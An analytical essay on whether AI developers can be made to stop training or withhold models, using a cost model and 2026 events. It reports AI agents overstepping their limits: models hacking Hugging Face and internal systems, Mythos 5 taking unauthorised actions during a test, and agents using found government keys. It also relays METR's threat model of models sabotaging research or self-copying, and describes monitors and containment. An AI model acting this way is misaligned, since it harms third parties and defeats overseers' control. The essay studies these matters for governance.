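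Karnofsky's other complaint is that the commitment distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. The example leaves out this problem because it takes the test result as given. If the developer runs the test itself, a heavier penalty for failing gives it a stronger reason to report a pass.

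Events in November 2026 fit this account. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and said that its newest released model had not met the threshold by itself. Anthropic would probably have been slower to volunteer this if the declaration had obliged it to stop training, but the actual consequences were much smaller.

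Critics objected less to the new policy than to the broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in reply to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. In his view, a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Hubinger, whom Habryka quoted, answered that he had been describing the limits the policy set, not promising that they would never change. His description was accurate, but people who asked whether Anthropic would really pause could easily have taken it as an assurance.

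Habryka nevertheless thinks the company was right to drop the policy, which he believes was unworkable from the start. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers that Anthropic withdraw the promise openly rather than quietly break it later, but says it must accept the loss of trust. Williams and Freund came to support the change too. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on its exception for reckless rivals, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

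Karnofsky denies that the company can revise its policy whenever it likes, noting that he spent about a year pushing for this change. The board must approve revisions after consulting the trust that chooses most of its members. This makes revision harder, but the people who can lift the restriction are still responsible for the company that would bear the loss. The history is good evidence that a company cannot reliably bind itself, but much weaker evidence about a rule that only a legislature could change.

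A company can also hold back a model without having promised to. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks and limited its employees' use of it. Dario Amodei said the company's filters against misuse were not yet good enough and the delay could last longer. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news.

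Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week delay probably does not qualify. If earnings halved every six months, the delay would cost the model in the example about 221 of its 1,500, roughly half the penalty needed to make the developer invest in safety beforehand.

### If rivals release anyway

Anthropic made the change mainly because it thought one company's restraint may achieve little. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

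In the example, H should count only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If a rival's model would cause 900 of the 1,200 in harm anyway, blocking this one prevents only 300, and the refusal rule makes society worse off. The rule becomes worth having once it prevents a little under half of the harm. This objection is serious when rivals are close behind with equally dangerous models, and weak when the developer is well ahead.

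However, every developer can make the same argument. Two companies with similar models can each truthfully say that refusing alone would prevent little harm, even though a rule binding both would prevent most of it. Anthropic responded with commitments that depend on what its rivals do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will do the same, delaying if necessary.

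These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also require evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack, and Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions apply.

Karnofsky does not expect agreements between companies to solve this. Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem, but he does not see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade governments. There may be a long period when a developer cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince anyone else that it is dangerous, and a pause during that period could look like a false alarm.

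If he is right, only a gatekeeper with authority over all the developers could make a refusal rule work. Williams and Freund therefore argue that Anthropic's own logic should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside auditing and limits on the speed of development. CyberScoop reports that Amodei would rather block models until suitable safeguards exist than limit computing power for research, because blocking rewards companies for building safer technology. Case C rests on the same reasoning. A law could apply it to careless companies too, though a national law would not stop a foreign developer.

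### When holding a model back does harm

Refusing to release a model could also cause harm. According to the AI Futures Notes post that warned about a growing gap between internal and public models, wide release lets people see what AI can do, spreads its abilities beyond one company, and gives outside researchers and defenders better tools. Giving access to a few chosen partners provides only some of these benefits. If a company holds back several generations and then releases its best model, society has to adjust to a much larger jump.

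The post's author is unsure how delay would affect misuse over several years. The effect may differ between biology, where attackers have a greater advantage, and hacking, where defenders benefit more from access. The author also admits that public release helps rivals with their own AI research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback.

In the running example, refusing release would have to do a lot of extra harm to make leniency the better policy. Only one model in twenty trips the threshold once the developer has invested, so the extra harm would have to exceed 3,700 per refusal. But real developers' models trip their thresholds much more often, so the harm from delay would also occur more often.

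The objection is stronger against a rule that covers only public release, because the developer could still use a blocked model internally to build its successors. For models close to automating AI research, the post's author would even prefer that companies release a model to the public before using it for their own research.

A better commitment would also restrict internal use, particularly using a model that has tripped a threshold to train the next one. Anthropic partly did this in its November decision, when it limited employees' access to the delayed model and said it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train future ones.

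### Thresholds written too early

The people who write a threshold may also misjudge what will be dangerous. In 2023, Anthropic planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, it decided that the abilities it had described did not justify those safeguards and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" for further tests. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two parts in February 2026, and revised the wording in April and July. The company wrote that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

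A developer can keep correcting its thresholds without losing the benefit of commitment if each change applies only to models whose training has not yet begun. In the example, the developer needs to know which rule will apply to a model by the time it decides whether to invest in safety. A different rule for the next model does not affect that decision.

Two of Anthropic's revisions would have failed this test. The company narrowed its security requirement just before Opus 4 went on sale, and the version that dropped the pause commitment took effect on the day its staff began using Claude Mythos. Karnofsky had been working on that rewrite for a year, so the date may be a coincidence, but applying the change only to later training runs would have removed the doubt about its timing.

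The rule would need an exception for new evidence of danger, like the one that lets the FDA withdraw its agreement to a trial design. It would also need to define clearly when training begins, because a developer that builds several releases on one base model could otherwise claim that training starts anew with each release.

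## Whether checks before and during training avoid the problem

Stopping a model before training, or partway through it, can still save money. Several proposals for regulating AI rely on such early decisions. *Certified Safe*, for example, proposes a regulator that would license training runs based partly on estimates of how the model's abilities will grow during the run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments start by requiring a risk assessment before each run and later move to approving or refusing runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

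### When to stop a run

Take a public-minded gatekeeper who expects that nobody will block the model once it is finished. Finishing it earns 1,500, uses up whatever the developer has yet to spend, and causes 1,200 of harm if the model trips the threshold. If p is the chance of a trip, finishing is worth

1,500 − remaining cost − 1,200p

Stopping is worth nothing, so the gatekeeper should stop if p is greater than

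(1,500 − remaining cost) / 1,200

Before the run, the remaining cost is 1,000, and the gatekeeper should stop if the chance that the model trips a safety threshold is above 42%. Halfway through, that cutoff is 83%. It reaches 100% once the developer has spent 700, and from then on the gatekeeper would let the run finish even if the model were certain to trip the threshold. For the last 30% of the spending, a check during training is therefore no better than one at the release gate.

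The chance that the model in the example trips the threshold is 30%, so the gatekeeper lets the run start. A check helps only if it can change that estimate. Before the run, a test that perfectly predicted whether the finished model would trip the threshold would prevent a loss of 700 in three cases out of ten, so it would be worth 210. Halfway through, the developer has already spent 500, so the test can save only the remaining 200 and is worth 60. Once the developer has spent the full 700, the test is worth nothing.

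A perfect test halfway through would also give the developer a reason to be careful, without any promise from the gatekeeper. Finishing a model that is sure to trip would lose 200 at that point, so the gatekeeper would stop the training. The developer would make the early safety investment to avoid being stopped and losing the 1,000 it still expected to make. Society would get 350, slightly more than the 325 it gets from a binding refusal at the release gate, because the developer would waste 500 instead of 1,000 on a model that trips.

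The gatekeeper has to allow for errors in real tests. To raise the estimate from 30% to 83% halfway through, a warning would have to be almost 12 times as common among models that will trip as among models that won't. A warning before the run would only have to be 1.7 times as common. If the gatekeeper believes the developer has already made the safety investment, the estimate starts at 5%, and a warning halfway through would have to be 95 times as common. The gatekeeper would therefore ignore most warnings about a developer it thought careful, and a developer that foresaw this would have less reason to be careful.

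The stopping rule also assumes the gatekeeper will learn nothing more after the decision. If the chance of tripping the threshold were 50%, the rule would forbid the run. But if a perfect test were due after the first 100 of spending, starting would be worth 200 on average, since the gatekeeper would be equally likely to stop at a loss of 100 or go on to gain 500. Justice Brennan used similar reasoning to defend licensing reactors in two steps. The two-step approach works only if the second decision comes early enough and the person making it is willing to stop.

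### Who is willing to stop

A developer that bears none of the harm is never willing to stop, because finishing the model is worth at least 500 to it at every stage, whatever the tests show. Holding the check earlier therefore makes no difference if the developer's own leaders decide whether to continue. A developer that expects to pay for half the harm would refuse to start a run with more than an 83% chance of tripping the safety threshold, but once it had spent the first 100, no test result would make it stop.

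A binding refusal at the release gate changes this. The developer then earns the 1,500 only if the model passes, and it would want to know early that a run was heading for a refusal. This table gives the chance of a trip above which each decision-maker would stop:

| Spent so far | Public-minded gatekeeper who expects release | Developer that bears no harm | The same developer, facing a binding refusal |
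|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | Never | 33% |
| 250 | 63% | Never | 50% |
| 500 | 83% | Never | 67% |
| 700 | Never | Never | 80% |
| 900 | Never | Never | 93% |

The selfish developer in the last column stops sooner than the public-minded gatekeeper in the first, because the developer loses the whole 1,500 if the model trips the threshold, while the gatekeeper counts a loss of only 1,200. Early checks therefore work best with a strict rule at the end. Without such a rule, someone other than the developer must have the power to halt the run.

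### What a gatekeeper can know before the run

The gatekeeper also needs a decent estimate of p. Before a run, developers can predict the model's loss quite well. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, explains that the loss follows regular laws as models grow, but that this kind of extrapolation fails when individual abilities jump suddenly. Safety thresholds concern individual abilities, such as hacking.

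In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz also points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pre-training.

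Trends across models are not much safer as a guide, because they can speed up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz reports a suspicion that the change is partly a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier break in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning, when the best score on its index of AI abilities began to rise almost twice as fast.

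Claude Mythos Preview was another jump in capability. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about the model, estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. A gatekeeper relying on the old trend would have underestimated the model, which Anthropic later withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities.

A developer has more to go on than the trend, because it knows its own plan and has run small experiments. But the gatekeeper needs the most assurance before training. To let the run start, it must be at least 58% sure that the model won't trip a safety threshold. To let the run continue, it needs to be only 17% sure halfway through, and it needs no assurance after 700 of spending.

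### What a partial run reveals

Engineers can test checkpoints during training, but an early checkpoint fails nearly every hard task, so its score is little help in predicting how good the finished model will be. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by measuring how well the model predicts each step of an expert's written solution, since a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step.

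They tried this on OLMo-3-7B, a small model with published checkpoints. Using the first 6% of pre-training, they predicted its final accuracy on ten sets of multiple-choice questions with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Predictions based on the loss were off by 5.9 points, and those based on the amount of training by 5.5. In the running example, the gatekeeper's bar is only 47% after 6% of the spending, so a forecast of danger this accurate would come early enough to be useful.

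It would be optimistic to expect reliable forecasts of danger soon. The existing forecasts cover a single small model and fairly easy questions, and simpler methods still forecast better on several of the ten question sets. Patel and colleagues have not tested their approach on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, as Astra did when it broke into a browser. They also cite 2025 research finding that only a minority of the usual forecasts of task performance extrapolate reliably. To forecast danger, a developer would also need expert solutions to dangerous tasks. Security companies could probably write up real attacks on software, but a collection of worked solutions for making biological weapons would itself be dangerous.

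Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models and statistical methods the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, usually with the run's settings and code, and had them forecast the rest of the curve. A score of 0 means doing no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means a perfect forecast. The best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves, barely ahead of a statistical method that used only the start of the curve (0.62). On the rewards that models earn during reinforcement learning, the best score was 0.43, and most methods hardly improved on repeating the last value.

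They also tested whether monitors could predict which runs would fail. Excluding a monitor that relied on part of the definition of failure, the best one caught 41% of the failures when allowed false alarms on one in five healthy runs. Its alarms were therefore about twice as common among failing runs as among healthy ones. A failed run is not a dangerous model, but the figures give a rough idea of how useful an early warning might be. If a test for danger were equally good, a warning would raise the gatekeeper's estimate of the probability of danger from 30% to 47%, which would justify stopping only during the first 6% of the spending.

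Information about earlier runs improved forecasts much more than extra effort did. When Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the complete curves of three similar runs, its error fell by 39% on average. A large developer has private records of such runs, so it can probably forecast its own models better than a regulator can. The nuclear regulator that issues combined licences can check a design itself, whereas an AI regulator might have to rely on estimates from a company that wants the run to go ahead.

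Researchers have had some success in predicting when an ability will suddenly appear, but so far only in small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on 466 training runs in which small models learned a task abruptly after a long period of apparent failure. The timing was predictable, but forecasts calibrated on one kind of training did not carry over to another, and one striking set of early-warning signals failed a preregistered confirmation test. The failure to carry over matters because a leading developer usually changes some part of its training method for its next model.

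Studies of whether a model helps people do harm give the best evidence of danger, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) explains that they can take months to plan, run and analyse. It proposes using past studies to work out how benchmark scores relate to harmful help, then estimating the danger of a new model from its scores alone. Developers would run human trials only as spot checks and for models whose estimated danger crossed a preset level. This method would suit checks during training because developers can run benchmarks on a checkpoint quickly, but so far it is only a proposal.

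### Abilities that arrive late

Even an excellent forecast made during pre-training would cover only part of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a column on a Chinese finance site, notes that in the same data GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but scored only 137. A check based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model.

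The figures come from Anthropic's reply to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits based on the loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that the loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica notes that Anthropic also said a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

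Suppose, as before, that pre-training accounts for 600 of the 1,000. When it ends, the gatekeeper's bar for stopping has risen to 92%, and reinforcement learning, the stage that gave o3 most of its advantage, has not yet begun. A company can still test during that stage, but by then a public-minded gatekeeper would need to be nearly certain to stop the project.

Gates that depend on the amount of computing have a similar weakness. *Certified Safe* would apply only to models whose developers plan to use more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting both pre-training and later training. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than this, in many cases far less. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the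 Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computing, which result from what developers do after pre-training.

*Certified Safe* would let a regulator make exceptions and include smaller models if their designs were unusual or their projected abilities worrying. The regulator would again have to rely on forecasts of abilities, which the computing limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

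### Money spent before the run begins

The 42% bar assumes that the developer can still save the whole 1,000 the day before training starts. Often it can't, because it signed contracts for computing capacity long before. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 is for capacity that has no other use and that the developer must pay for even if it cancels the run. Cancelling then saves only 400, and the bar starts at 92% instead of 42%. A check before the run would come almost as late, in economic terms, as one at the release gate.

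This argument's weak point is its assumption that the capacity has no other use. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the best AI chips were in short supply and that a frontier run occupied a large part of a company's computing power for months. A developer that cancels a run can use that computing power to serve customers or train something else. Zhao and colleagues describe researchers routinely stopping unpromising runs to free computing power for the next one. The contract price is sunk, but using the chips for this model means giving up their other uses, and the gatekeeper should count that as an avoidable cost.

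If the other use is worth 600, the bar falls back to 42%. If it is worth more than 740, the gatekeeper should refuse even the original model, which has a 30% chance of tripping the threshold. The other use must be fairly safe, because a developer that used the freed capacity for an equally risky model would not avoid the problem.

A company with more demand than it can serve can therefore hardly use its computing contracts to justify starting a risky run. The 92% bar applies to a company with idle chips, probably because of disappointing sales. Such a company would also be the most desperate for a new product.

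A check just before the final training run can also come too late if most of the money has already gone to experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If the 1,000 in the example covered all the work on a model and the final run were a fifth of it, a check just before that run could save only 200. The gatekeeper would then never refuse, even if the model were certain to trip the threshold. An effective check would have to come before the experiments, but much of the information about the model comes from them.

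### Where a run begins

A check before training also needs a definite starting point. Pre-training has one, but reinforcement learning does not, because a developer can repeatedly return to the same base model with new tasks and release several products from it. According to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, agents that keep learning while people use them would have no separate training phase to check.

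A developer can call the same round of reinforcement learning a new run if that brings looser rules, or a continuation of an old run if a regulator must approve each new one. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can at least halt reinforcement learning when it chooses to.

The choice of description also affects the stopping rule. With the base model already paid for, the bar starts at 92% for a round of reinforcement learning that costs 400 and leads to a product worth 1,500. If the round instead upgrades a model already on sale and adds only 500 in earnings, a public-minded gatekeeper would refuse to release a version that tripped a threshold, so the round is worth its cost of 400 only if the chance of a trip is below 20%. A gatekeeper can therefore be much stricter with an upgrade.

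A regulator could avoid arguments about where training runs begin by requiring a check each time a developer spends a fixed amount of money or computing on a model, whatever the developer calls the work. In the example, the gatekeeper's bar rises by about 8 percentage points with each further 100 of spending, so checks at that interval would limit how far it rose between decisions. This would require more testing, and a fixed schedule can lead teams to rush the tests, as Anthropic's did.

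### Danger before release

All these calculations assume a model is harmless until someone releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives a reason for early checks unrelated to sunk costs. Crash-testing cars before they go on sale makes sense because the danger comes from driving them, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, as a dangerous pathogen can in the laboratory.

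METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before release. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own, sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, possibly while still in training. A test just before release would be too late to prevent harm that occurred earlier.

METR adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end the risks from customer or staff use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as it keeps the weights. Deleting them would end that risk, but the company would lose the salvage value that makes it cheaper not to release the model.

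Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 in harm comes from the model's existence and only 900 from its release. A gatekeeper deciding on release can no longer prevent the 300, so releasing a model that trips the threshold looks better than withholding it by 600 instead of 300. A binding refusal to release would prevent the 900 but not the 300. Under that rule, if the developer skipped its safety investment, the project would be worth −40 to society, compared with 50 when all the harm came from release. The training run should not start in that case, and only a check before training could prevent it.

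Events since METR published its argument in January 2025 have mostly strengthened it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Anthropic's strongest public model.

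METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. CFG would go further and have governments define which systems are too risky to develop at all. Both proposals depend on forecasts that are still poor. But METR also recommends securing the weights before building stronger models and monitoring how staff and AI agents use them. A developer can take these steps for every large training run without knowing whether the model will trip a threshold.

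## Training-stage gates in practice

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for safety reasons, OpenAI twice and Anthropic once. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of whether developers find it easier to stop during training than to refuse a release. OpenAI has since proposed rules that would require routine checks during training, while most of the requirements set by lawmakers apply at or near release.

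### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI gave two reasons for its first pause. Models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and on 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. The pause began after the break-in, before the decision about Astra. OpenAI wrote that immediately after the incident it paused research runs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with a path to the internet, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July.

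The company soon reopened a narrower and safer way to run code, then reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In response to the finding about Astra, OpenAI applied its tightest security to all work on Astra or on hacking. It gave safety research priority, but on 18 August many of the jobs under the tighter security were still waiting to move to systems that met the new standard.

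OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The dates make that a little hard to believe. But the threshold did matter, because the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to halting work on a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI did not publish the cost of the pause, saying only that it involved "great cost and delays". Forlini reports that experts estimated the computing used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is far less than the cost of a large training run. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. In the running example, if reinforcement learning accounts for 400 of the 1,000 and all of that is used to generate the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring would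 add about 80.

A two-week delay would cost the developer in the example about 6 if it only pushed sales back, and about 78 if the developer's earnings halved every six months. Idle chips could add to this cost. At the rents Epoch AI's researchers assumed, 100,000 chips cost $50 million to $100 million over two weeks. But OpenAI kept smaller training runs, tests and product work going, so many of its chips were probably still in use.

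OpenAI did not name the person or committee that ordered the pause. It used the two weeks to harden its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. It also gave conditions for restarting the work still on hold on 18 August. Jobs involving Astra or hacking had to meet the new security standard. Before the largest planned run, OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but it did not specify in its announcement how much evidence would be enough.

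### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's second

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks.

Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the British government's AI Security Institute. If the pause began soon afterwards, it was still under way or had only just ended when Anthropic suggested that it did not need to pause.

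Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had continued to believe it was in a simulation after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet, and had been willing to do harm to finish its task. The company built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks anything resembling an escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the pause. According to Nolan's report, Anthropic did not disclose what the pause cost, who ordered it or what had to happen before training could resume.

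OpenAI's second halt came on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys that gave access to government data, though they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they posted public information elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

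Because the known harm was slight and the incidents were already weeks or months old, OpenAI may have been responding as much to the publicity as to the danger. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company resumed frontier training in offline environments after using its strongest models to attack them. The halt probably lasted no more than about four weeks. In the example, a delay that long would cost about 150 if earnings halved every six months.

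| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | OpenAI, from 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Break-in at Hugging Face, then Astra's possible Critical rating | Two incidents reported in late July | Agents exceeding their instructions on government websites |
| Length | Two weeks for models near release, longer for the largest planned run | Several weeks | Probably four weeks at most |
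| Published cost | Monitoring at about 20% of the computing it watches, but no total | None | None |
| Who ordered it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Stated condition for restarting | New security standard for work on Astra or hacking, more evidence of alignment for the largest planned run | None | Confidence in additional safeguards |

### How the pauses compare with refusing a release

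The stopping rule in the previous section is about whether to finish a run, whereas these pauses affected only when a run would finish, and neither company announced that it had abandoned one. A pause postpones the remaining spending but doesn't reduce it. It is therefore best compared with a delayed release, such as the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November, and developers seem about equally willing to wait at either stage. Giving up a model costs far more, up to 1,500 in the example.

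A public-minded gatekeeper who expected the model to be sold regardless of the test results would accept a two-week pause costing 78 if it lowered the chance of tripping a safety threshold by at least 6.5 percentage points. A developer that bore none of the harm would pause only if something else, such as a binding refusal at the release gate, made a trip expensive. It would then pause if two weeks of safety work could cut the chance from 30% to about 26%.

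OpenAI and Anthropic faced no binding refusal, but they had other reasons to pause. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look more careful without slowing so much that they lost customers. More than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. A model that escapes during a test can also harm its own developer. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research systems.

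OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for only two weeks on the models it meant to release, but on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. This fits the sunk-cost argument, because OpenAI had already paid for most of the work on the models it paused briefly, while much of the cost of the planned run was presumably still avoidable. It released one of those models, Astra, about two weeks later. But the largest run was probably also the riskiest, so a careful company might have done the same even if it ignored money.

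All three pauses came after something had gone wrong. A training-stage gate is supposed to work earlier, by stopping a run based on a forecast of what the model may become, and neither company published such a forecast. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Economic reasoning supports him, because the prospect of a pause can make a developer more careful beforehand only if the developer knows what would cause one.

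### Safety cases for a training run

OpenAI moved towards more predictable checks on 28 September, three days after its second halt began. In its guidelines, it asks for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes this will develop into safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants such arguments earlier, during training. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity.

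The guidelines' most detailed requirements concern the training run itself, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. Developers should check the training data and graders for flaws that would reward bad behaviour, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. They should isolate the model from other systems, keep attacking that isolation to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what the model did. A monitoring system should catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

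Under OpenAI's process, another member of the team writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the people training the model must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI should start pausing every run that relies on it.

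Unlike the earlier pauses, these rules make stopping easier. The run stops when nobody answers an alert, so somebody has to act for it to continue. Each stop also costs little. If an alert halted the whole run for an hour, the developer in the example would lose about $240,000 of earnings, which is hardly worth arguing over. But a thousand false alarms would cost about $220 million, and the team would want a less sensitive monitor long before that.

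The vetoes should also help, though probably less than they appear to, because the three leaders work for the same company, talk to each other and have a stake in the same model. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of blocking a weak case, at least one of them would block it about half the time, but their shared position probably makes the real chance lower. Nobody in the group answers to the people the model might harm, so the arrangement falls short of the kind of veto that the history of nuclear power seemed to support.

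A more basic limitation is that a safety case for a training run mainly has to show that the model will not escape or do damage while it trains. Developers can write one now because it does not require them to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. But a model could train safely in a sealed environment and still come out able to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would then reach the release gate with the training money already spent, so the sunk-cost problem would remain. OpenAI could partly close this gap by requiring each safety case to state, before the run, what the company will do if the finished model trips a threshold.

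By November, OpenAI had joined these checks into a sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out containment during research, alignment testing and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once customers have it. Research models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). For research jobs, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, which solves the engineering part of the problem, but someone still has to be willing to give the instruction.

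### A shared limit based on predicting text

A company that stops alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI had already promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a common rule for the leading developers. The companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and move those limits as confidence in safety grows. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

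OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to tell when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. It carries the same information as the loss discussed in the previous section. (If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.)

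A limit on loss has one advantage as a trigger for a training-stage gate. Developers can predict the loss before a run, so a company would know whether its next model would cross the limit before spending any of the 1,000, which a threshold based on hacking ability would not allow.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He objected that the measure misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, and he thought companies could easily game it. For example, a developer could stop pre-training just short of the limit and spend the money it saved on reinforcement learning.

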